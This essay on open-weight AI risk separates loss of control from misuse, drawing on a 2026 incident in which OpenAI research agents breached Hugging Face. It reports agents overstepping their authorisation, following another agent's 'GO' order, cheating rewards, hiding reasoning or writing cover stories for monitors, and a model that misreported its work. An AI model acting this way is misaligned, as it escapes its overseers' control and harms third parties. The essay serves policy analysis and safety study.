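3. If one company did raise the alarm, others would go on publishing weights, and a single capable open model creates nearly as much danger as several.
4. Governments could not stop this in time. A ban would need the cooperation of every major power within a few months, and because people would still have saved and leaked copies, enforcing it would take severe penalties and extreme surveillance.
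5. Some users will take no precautions. In April 2023, an anonymous developer instructed ChaosGPT, a primitive agent, to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, but somebody was willing to try.

The conclusion is that loss of control in open models is a serious global risk, and nobody has a technical remedy or a workable policy for it.

The events of 2026 support much of this. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than six weeks after OpenAI admitted to the July breach, and specialists still disagree about whether the breach was an alignment failure or a security failure. The evidence on how companies report incidents is more mixed. OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, but the public learned of it only after the breach. However, the day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI described a separate case in which an unreleased model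 escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins that its victims had not noticed.

The argument is weaker on how much damage an escape would do. Its premises show that nobody can reliably prevent an escape, but its conclusion also requires that an agent built on a published model could do damage that defenders with better models could not contain. Hugging Face shut out agents running on a closed research model at least as capable as anything then available to download. That is somewhat reassuring, although the attack was already fading when it did so and the agents were not trying to cause damage.

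Scott Alexander in effect replies in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten. Alexander accepts that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it. But closed models are about six months ahead and, in Alexander's view, likely to stay there. If developers align their closed models and the open ones are dangerous, people will have six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers even after that. If developers fail to align their closed models, open weights aren't the original source of the danger.

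This provides less warning the longer a developer takes to understand what it has seen. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the first note that one agent left for others, on 12 May, and 20 July, when the company connected its agents to the breach. Subtracting ten weeks from a six-month lag leaves about 16 weeks to prepare. A lag of four months, the lower end of the UK institute's July estimate, leaves about seven weeks. A lag of three months leaves about three weeks, which is little time for governments to reach agreement and less than many companies take to install a patch.

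One point in Alexander's favour is that researchers usually measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer has had the model for longer. OpenAI never intended to release its research model. A developer could give the world more than six months' warning if it promptly reported what it saw in such models, but none if it kept quiet.

A longer lag does not help with dangers that appear first in closed models. The July breach is an example, because no less capable model had caused a comparable incident that could have served as a warning. Alexander's reply is about how much danger open models add, but it leaves out the situation developers faced in 2026. Their closed models were not reliably aligned, but they were not catastrophic either, because staff could shut them down, lock away their weights and repair the test environment. When an open-weight model reaches the same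 level, it may overstep just as often, and many people running it will have none of those defences, so publishing it adds danger even though the closed models were imperfect too.

A model that people have already downloaded may also become more capable after its release. In early 2025, researchers showed that further training on just 1,000 worked examples could teach an existing open-weight model to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics. A model that seems safe on release could become dangerous later if someone finds a better way to train it or connects it to better tools.

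Alexander's argument is a good reason not to treat every new open-weight model as an emergency. It is less convincing as a reason to rely on the lag, because the lag is shrinking and helps only if companies report problems quickly.

### Agents set loose on purpose

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. The agent broke into an exposed server, then attacked a production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted entire databases and left a ransom note. When one step failed, it found the cause and corrected the mistake within 31 seconds. But it never saved the encryption key or sent it to anyone, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

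Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports a more sceptical view from Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks an unskilled human operator still directed the agent. If he is right, the attack was ordinary misuse. Sysdig's account is compatible with this view, because an agent can carry out every step after a person has chosen the goal.

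The lost key is harder to classify. Extortionists generally want their victims to believe that paying will work, so the operator probably did not intend to make recovery impossible. Clark also found that the payment address in the ransom note matches a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, though it is also a live wallet. The operator may have supplied the address, or the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Whether the agent exceeded its operator's limits depends on instructions that Clark has not seen. If the operator only told the agent to extort money and it did so incompetently, the case counts as misuse.

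A person could go further and start an agent with no limits and no means of stopping it. Under the definitions used here, this would always be misuse, because an agent can't exceed limits that nobody set. But for everyone else it would have the worst feature of a loss of control, since arresting the person responsible would not stop the agent. The developer of a closed model could still cut the agent off, but if it ran on downloaded weights, only the owners of the machines it was using could do so.

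OpenAI expects criminals to adopt coordinated groups of agents like those in the July breach and use them for more sophisticated attacks. Alexander finds human misuse more troubling than the escape of open models, but thinks it will correct itself. On this view, criminals will cause some billions of dollars in damage, and governments will then react, perhaps by banning open weights, long before the internet collapses. The view relies on early warnings such as the attack Clark describes, but a ban would come too late to stop criminals from using the model that prompted it.

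### Events, causes and responsibilities

The distinction between loss of control and misuse works poorly for classifying whole events but better for classifying their causes. Hugging Face could not have classified the July breach while it was happening, and the ransomware attack may have involved a person's order at one step and an agent's overreach at another. For each step of an attack, an assessor can ask whether it served the goal of the person running the agent. If it did, the assessor needs to estimate how many people want to attack and how much the model helps them; otherwise, the assessor needs to estimate how often models overstep and how often containment fails.

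Responsibilities depend more on who holds the weights and who runs the machines. The criminals with the stolen key and a thief with stolen weights would both be misusing a model, but Anthropic could stop only the criminals with the key. An agent's escape from OpenAI and an agent's escape from a small firm have the same kind of cause, but only OpenAI can withdraw the model itself.

Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the breach differed from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of hand. One difference is intent. Robert Morris, the student who released the worm, did not intend the damage it did, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access other people's computers without permission. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended unauthorized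 access. If a court found the company at fault, it would more likely be for carelessness, which is not part of the definition of loss of control.

A risk assessment has to identify causes to estimate how likely each kind of harm is, and responsibilities to decide who should do what about it, but it doesn't need to assign each event to a single threat. An incident database could record the harm once and list every cause and every party that could have prevented it. For the ransomware attack, the entry would include that the operator launched the agent, the agent failed to keep the key, and the victim had left a database server open to the internet.

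## What evidence about one threat shows about the other

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. On 20 July, news broke that parts of the US administration had repeatedly considered limits on Chinese open models. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its agents, which ran on a closed model, had carried out the breach. People on both sides of the argument over open weights used the breach as evidence.

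### The July dispute

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They did not mention Hugging Face's breach, but the letter appeared three days after OpenAI's admission, so most readers probably made the connection.

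The August copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* also lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI. In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Anthropic was not among them.

Accounts differ on what prompted the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, while Time's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects it to the fallout from the breach. The order of events supports Axios' account. The trade-news site PPC Land traces the administration's interest in restrictions back to the previous year, so the dispute was already under way when the breach gave it a new example.

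Perrigo reports that many people saw the breach as a sign of worse attacks to come once open models catch up. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* calls it a "live test" of an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that capable open models are hard to control because nobody can revoke published weights. The breach didn't test that argument, because OpenAI held the weights of the models behind it. Afterwards OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model, which a developer can't do with a model it has published.

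Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, drew the opposite lesson in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. A closed model had carried out the attack, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open model had helped. Ng called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

Financial interests explain some of the positions. As Axios points out, Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. But OpenAI signed the letter, so a company's business model doesn't reliably predict its position, and it is an even worse guide to whether the company's arguments are sound.

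### What the two threats have in common

Evidence about one threat bears on the other only through factors that affect both, and capability is one of these.

The state of the world's software also affects both threats, because an unpatched machine is open to an escaped agent and a criminal alike. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before the updated browser reaches its roughly 200 million users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could use that interval. The model worked out the flaws from the published fixes and compromised six recent releases of Firefox, using about $1,000 of computing per attack. The agents in the July breach found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet, where a thief could also have found them.

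Evidence about propensity, containment and attackers' intentions doesn't carry over from one threat to the other in this way. The number of criminals and an agent's obedience don't affect each other.

### From a closed model's escape to the danger of open ones

Some people argue that open models must be dangerous because a closed model of equal ability broke out, but that breakout is weak evidence that open models will break out too. A model needs ability to escape, but models of broadly similar ability differ widely in how often they try. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found its own models far less prone to overstepping when run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. With so much variation inside one company, OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to how Z.ai's or Moonshot's models will behave.

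Direct tests of open models are a better guide, and the few that exist are not reassuring. Pogorelec reports that Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Reciting code is much less serious than attacking a company, but in both cases a model broke a rule that kept it from a better result. There may also have been an actual escape. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article republished by ChinaTechNews, mentions independent researchers who found agents getting out of a test, and links to a story about Kimi K3 escaping a sandbox.

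Open and closed models may also overstep for the same reason. OpenAI suspects that training contributed to the July breach by rewarding agents that cheated. Z.ai also trains its models with rewards, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company tried to stop GLM-5.3 from exploiting loopholes in them. Irregular's result suggests that it did not fully succeed. A shared training method is a better reason than equal ability to expect trouble from open models, but it can't show how much to expect.

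OpenAI's failure to contain its agents is evidence about other firms only by comparison. If a company with OpenAI's money and staff couldn't contain its agents, a small firm running an equally capable model will probably struggle too. But OpenAI had left its best monitors off and let some agents run for days on problems that may have had no solution. A small firm that avoided those mistakes could do better.

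The argument is much stronger if the danger is misuse, because only capability needs to carry over. The July agents got deep into the systems of a real company with a security team, which is stronger evidence of capability than success on an undefended cyber range. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, "including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities", and that others might then deliberately use them for attacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

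"Soon" is plausible. In Z.ai's own tests in August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5, so open models had not yet caught up. If they are four to seven months behind, one should match the July agents between November 2026 and February 2027. Repeating the breach would still take a great deal of computing, because about 700 agents took part, and a criminal gang would have to pay for that or use fewer agents.

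The limited harm in July depended on the agents' goals, so it isn't reassuring about misuse. A ransomware gang with the same access could have locked Hugging Face's data.

### Whether the breach shows that closed models are no safer

The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote of the breach, "Closed weights did not prevent it" (*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026). That is true, but it counts against closed models only if developers keep weights private to stop agents from escaping during tests. They do it mainly to control who can use and copy the model. OpenAI's weights did not leak during the breach, and the agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers.

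Developers test a model before they decide whether to publish it. Let *T* be the expected harm from a developer's own training and tests, *K* the later harm if it keeps the weights, and *P* the later harm if it publishes them. It is choosing between these totals:

*Keep the weights: T + K*

*Publish the weights: T + P*

The difference in risk between publishing a model and keeping it closed is *P − K*, because *T* cancels. The July breach happened during a test, so it is a reason to raise the estimate of *T*, but it is hardly a reason to think that publishing is as safe as keeping the model closed. *K* may well be smaller than *P* because, as AISI notes, monitoring and bans require control over access.

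Openness may reduce *T* for later models, because what outsiders learn from one open model can make tests of the next one safer. The July letter argues that openness lets a broad community examine how models behave and find their weaknesses. Irregular, for example, could test GLM-5.3 from the published files, whereas METR and Redwood could not run OpenAI's research model even after the breach. But outsiders can study an open model only after its release, so their findings come too late for that model.

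The signatories wrote only that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, not that closed models are no safer than open ones. The breach supports their claim, because OpenAI's agents had been exchanging forbidden messages since May and nobody outside the company could have known. Mishcon de Reya also does not call the two equally safe. It accepts that restricting weights makes attacks harder for less capable attackers and may gain time, but thinks this does little against a state or anyone else who can train or steal a model.

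### Whether openness helps defenders or attackers more

According to the signatories, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to develop open AI tools for defence. Nvidia cited Hugging Face's difficulties with commercial models as proof that defenders must be able to run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines.

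Defenders need open-weight models outside emergencies too. Mishcon de Reya describes security work that commercial services regularly refuse even when the client has authorised it in writing, such as reproducing an exploit or analysing an attacker's tools. Other work involves data that can't leave the premises. Software makers also benefit. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. Even Fasano and colleagues, who warn that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, say that its abilities can help defenders.

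The breach supports a narrower conclusion than Nvidia and Ng draw from it. Hugging Face says it used an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack logs, whereas Perrigo reports that it could detect the intrusion only with an open model's help. GLM-5.2 was very useful to the investigators despite being poor at building exploits. The breach is therefore a good argument for making models like GLM-5.2 available to defenders, but a weaker one for publishing models that can also build exploits.

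Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic. He denied ever wanting a ban on open models and agreed that they widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

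Defenders are better placed in software than in biology, because a company can run a model on its own code before releasing it and can fix a flaw in days. But attackers can reuse an exploit indefinitely and need only one weakness, while defenders have to cover everything, as Mishcon de Reya observes. In the Firefox experiment, Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws, but publishing the fixes gave an attacker the information needed to exploit them in browsers that had not yet updated. Equal access to the same model would not have helped the users of those browsers.

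If releasing a model makes attackers' attempts succeed 1.5 times as often, defenders using the same model would have to prevent a third of those successes to restore the old rate. They might prevent more than that within a year, as they find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. In the first weeks, before anyone has installed the repairs, they will probably prevent less. The balance also differs between victims, because a bank may use the model to check its systems while a small hospital faces better-equipped criminals and gets no help from the model.

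Another argument for openness is that restrictions deprive only the people who obey them. The Next Web noted that Anthropic made much the same argument in June, when a US export-control order led it to switch off two of its models worldwide. Anthropic objected that the ability behind the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The argument holds when criminals can already get the ability elsewhere, but not for the first open model to reach a new level, because until that model is released, the restriction keeps the ability from criminals too.

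Nobody has directly compared the attacks that releasing an open-weight model made possible with those it helped prevent, and the prevented ones leave no trace. The July breach can't provide this comparison, because it shows one defender using an open model and no attacker using one.

### What a quiet autumn shows about disobedient models

Lambert pointed out that few publicly known attacks followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Lambert was writing about misuse by criminals and other hostile users, and did not claim that fears about loss of control are exaggerated too. But readers could easily extend the conclusion to loss of control, because Lambert was criticizing people in the AI safety community who worry about both threats.

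Wrong forecasts about misuse are a poor reason to dismiss warnings about loss of control, because a forecaster can do better on one threat than on the other. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, predicted in April that giving attackers Mythos Preview would cause "chaos", a forecast Lambert considers more reasonable than most. By the end of October, Lambert thought the chaos had been confined to those who run large digital products. But Mowshowitz also thought the July breach was close to what people worried about loss of control had predicted.

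Evidence about misuse also bears on loss of control when it concerns factors that both threats share. Attacks may have been rare because GLM-5.3 is less capable in practice than in tests, or because the world's software is sturdier than people feared. Either explanation would be reassuring about escaped agents too. But attacks may also have been rare because criminals were slow to adopt the model or content with their old methods, which would not be evidence about whether agents stay within their limits. Ament and colleagues' success with Firefox makes the reassuring explanations less likely, at least for browsers. Criminals' habits remain a strong candidate, though attacks may also have happened without anyone tracing them.

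Loss of control also doesn't require criminals. The July breach happened before Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, and the agents didn't need a profit motive or months of practice. Researchers could better judge whether fears about loss of control are exaggerated by counting how often agents overstep than by counting ransomware victims.

### Refusing criminals and obeying developers

Claude's safeguards proved much harder to bypass than GLM-5.3's, which suggests that Claude resists misuse better. A company choosing between them might infer that Claude is also more likely to stay within its developer's limits. That inference assumes that a single trait, such as good character, produces both kinds of behaviour.

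Much of a closed model's resistance to misuse may come from the filters around it rather than from its character. A model that has learned to refuse mostly reacts to requests that look criminal. In the July tests, OpenAI's request was legitimate, and the agents came up with the idea of attacking Hugging Face on their own while working on it. Claude models also broke into real organisations in 2026 while working on exercises that Anthropic had set them.

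The breach is an imperfect test of the assumption, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals. But one exchange shows how easily an agent's objection to causing harm can be overridden. An agent was planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems and reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and proceeded. A model could refuse every stranger who asked for help with a crime and still follow another agent's orders in this way.

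Refusal and obedience can conflict, because a model that refuses a criminal's request is disobeying the person who runs it. GLM-5.3 did badly at both in Irregular's tests, refusing none of the attack tasks and breaking an explicit rule.

The two traits overlap somewhat. Some OpenAI agents left the message board because they considered the attack unethical, and the same judgement might lead a model to refuse a criminal's request. Resistance to misuse is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in general, and a buyer would learn more by testing that behaviour directly. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows task restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. Monitoring can help with both threats if it examines the model's actions as well as the user's requests.

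## Why the two threats need different responses

Evidence about one threat is often a poor guide to the other, and a measure that works against one can likewise leave the other untouched. The case for separate responses starts from who is able to act, and when. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can prevent its own models from escaping while it trains and tests them.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them or monitor how people use them.
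3. Loss of control in a developer's tests therefore calls for duties on the developer during training and testing. Misuse of open-weight models calls for a decision before release and, after that, for defence by everyone else.

### Whether developers can prevent escapes

OpenAI's response to the July breach is the best example of what a developer can do. The company first stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. By 23 October, OpenAI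 was resuming frontier training in offline environments after having its strongest models attack them, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that then halts a model's output within 35 seconds and also stops the models if the switch fails.

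Together these steps should take little more than an hour. In July, OpenAI's agents had internet access for 11 days before the company began to shut down the evaluation. Their spread through Hugging Face's systems alone took almost 13 hours. A response within an hour would have ended the intrusion near its start, if the monitors had noticed it.

OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training. It reports that its graders now give credit to a model that recognises a broken task, asks for clarification or stops, and that it is building exercises to teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the new training controls target deception and attempts to bypass safeguards.

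These measures may fail against more capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the monitors. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

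OpenAI also first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company's August report still treated a deep problem as a mostly ordinary one.

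But a developer that can't contain a model can stop running it or choose not to train it, options a hospital doesn't have. So if containment becomes harder, the developer's duty becomes stricter and doesn't pass to anyone else. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes some way in this direction by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

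Developers can prevent escapes, but they may not do so. OpenAI missed several chances before July, and some of the employees Mills spoke to fear that executives will choose profits over safety. This is a reason to make the duties binding.

### Whether published weights are beyond recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also note that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

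One can object that this exaggerates the difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that takedowns and safer replacements can still limit the use of a harmful model. Many people also use open-weight models through companies that host them, and these hosts can watch for abuse much as developers of closed models do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require hosts to secure the systems they control.

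Measures such as takedowns mostly stop the attackers who are least likely to succeed. Suppose 1,500 casual attackers each have a 1 per cent chance of success and 500 determined attackers each have a 20 per cent chance. The expected total is 115 successful attacks, and a takedown that stopped every casual attacker but none of the determined ones would prevent only 15 of them. These numbers are invented, but determined attackers can also run a saved copy of the model on rented machines, where no host reads their requests.

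Taking down a model and releasing a corrected version is more useful against loss of control than against misuse. A firm whose agent keeps accessing other companies' systems without permission wants the corrected version and will probably install it, whereas an extortionist has no reason to replace a copy that works.

### Whether responsibilities divide so neatly

Both threats can arise whether or not a developer is monitoring the model, although the conclusion assigns loss of control to developers and misuse to everyone else. A small firm can lose control of an agent it built on a downloaded model, and criminals have misused closed models that the developers were monitoring.

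OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the company's precautions into three stages: containment during research; alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model; and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access. A company that publishes weights can take all the precautions in the first two stages but loses most of those in the third, because it can't block or monitor anything on other people's machines.

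It is better, then, to hold people responsible for what they have the power to control. Whoever runs a model is responsible for what its agents do, and its publisher is responsible for the decision to release it. OpenAI proposes a similar approach, in which developers, hosts, businesses and users must each secure the systems they control. The original conclusion still holds in a narrower form. When a criminal runs a downloaded copy, only the criminal controls the model, so the only protections are the choice made before release and the victim's defences.

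Misuse also raises a question of fairness, because a hospital that has to buy better defences is paying for someone else's decision to release a model. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a similar complaint about loss of control. In July he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Governments could ask for similar contributions from companies that publish models with strong hacking skills, though collecting them from a foreign developer would be difficult.

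### What each measure does

| Measure | Effect on loss of control | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating and monitoring models under test | Makes escapes rarer and shorter | Makes theft of the weights harder, but has no effect after publication |
| Withholding weights | None in the developer's own tests; prevents escapes by agents that others would have built | Keeps filters and bans in force, unless somebody steals the weights |
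| Staged access for defenders | Indirect: leaves an escaped agent fewer flaws to exploit | Gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the model |
| Faster patching | Limits what an escaped agent can break into | Limits what a criminal can break into |
| Pre-release testing | Can reveal a tendency to overstep, but may itself cause an escape | Shows what attackers would gain while the developer can still hold the model back |
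| Shutdown powers | Strong, if somebody notices in time | Works on a closed service but not on downloaded copies |
| Chip export limits | None inside American companies; may slow the training of risky models elsewhere | May delay capable open-weight models, but cannot recall existing ones |
| Bans on business use of foreign open models | Prevents escapes at firms that would have run those models | None on criminals; takes a tool from law-abiding defenders |

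Of the possible responses, shutdown powers differ most in how well they work against the two threats. A switch like OpenAI's works because the company tracks every job its models run in research. A government could order a developer to use such a switch, but to shut down a downloaded model, it would first have to find each machine running it and the machine's owner.

Chip limits take effect slowly and mostly restrict training, which needs far more chips than running the finished model. A criminal who wants to use GLM-5.3 needs only about ten chips and can rent them in a country that has no restrictions. Limits that delayed the next such model by six months would still help if defenders used the time.

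### Keeping a model inside the company

If a developer never releases its best model, no customer can misuse it, and nobody outside can strip its safeguards unless the weights leak. But agents running on the model can still escape from the developer's computers, as agents running on OpenAI's unreleased research model did in July.

By November, employees at both leading American companies were arguing about this choice. Mills reports that many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Another was to stop training new models, which appealed to those who doubted anyone would find a technical fix.

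An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

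The employees are anonymous and outsiders can't check how hard the models are to control, but Anthropic's point holds either way. Internal use could even make an escape more likely, because a company that can't sell access to a model has more computing power left to run it on its own research, and each run is another chance to escape. The agents would also be working close to the company's weights, training code and monitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses this problem at its highest capability level by requiring safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

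Secrecy prevents outside researchers from testing a model and defenders from using it to find flaws. Mills mentions a compromise in which companies keep the model to themselves but let outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. This would reduce the opportunities for misuse but not eliminate them, and it would not prevent a model from escaping during the company's own research.

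OpenAI had already held back one model for reasons closer to loss of control than to misuse. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

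That combination is worrying because people supervise an agent less closely when it needs less help, so they depend more on its own reports. OpenAI shelved the model, which kept it out of ChatGPT and its coding product, where it would have run far more often than in any test. This protected customers and the outsiders their agents might have harmed, but it would not protect OpenAI if staff kept using the model internally.

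The decision is some evidence against the fear that companies always put profit ahead of the public interest. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and the public's were roughly aligned in this case. They are less aligned on misuse. When a model helps a criminal break into a hospital, the paying customer gets what he wanted and the hospital is harmed. Market pressure is therefore likely to do less to prevent misuse than to prevent agents from disobeying.

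### Banning American firms from using foreign open models

In July, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies. Dario Amodei, who had declined to sign the open letter defending such models, also opposed the ban. In his statement for Anthropic, he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would make US companies delete their copies without stopping ransomware gangs abroad from using the models.

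Amodei separated two dangers. His main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret. His second concern is cyberattacks, biological attacks, and models with serious alignment problems. He thinks open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones in these areas.

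He proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American models.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, the name for training a model on another's answers. He thinks this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones.
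- Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The chip and distillation measures are aimed mainly at rival governments and affect misuse only indirectly, by slowing the training of models that US law can't regulate. Testing addresses misuse and misalignment directly, but it prevents harm only if a bad result can block a model's release. A US law could block a release by an American developer but not one by Z.ai. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he hopes for limited cooperation because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Cooperation on cyberattacks may be harder because governments carry them out themselves.

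Amodei's case against a ban is convincing on misuse, but he goes too far when he says a ban would do nothing about his second concern, which includes misaligned models. If a Chinese model tends to break rules, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests, a ban would mean fewer American businesses running it and so fewer agents to lose control of. But a ban is a clumsy way to do this, because it would also cover models that behave well. A rule about how firms supervise their agents would target the danger directly and would apply to American models too.

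A ban would also take away models that some victims use to defend themselves, including the one that helped Hugging Face. Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the American company was defending itself against American models with the help of a Chinese one.

Axios reports that critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever his goal. His opposition to the ban supports his denial, although limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

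### What a developer can do before publishing weights

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. According to Axios, the company claims its GLM models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel.

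The two-week delay did little for the model's own safeguards, which Anthropic's researchers later bypassed easily. Its value depended on how many flaws defenders repaired in that time, and many organisations take more than two weeks to install a single patch. Anthropic had given defenders more than four months with Mythos Preview. Z.ai also set the length of the delay at the outset. A staged release can inform the decision to release only if the developer is willing to change the date or cancel when the early stages go badly.

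Better safeguards have to be built into the model before anyone downloads it, because users can switch off an external filter. Casper and colleagues divide the technical options into five groups: curating the training data, training methods that resist tampering, tests in which evaluators tamper with the model themselves, staged release, and ways of tracing models after publication. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two most important measures are data curation and an audit in which testers have full access to the model.

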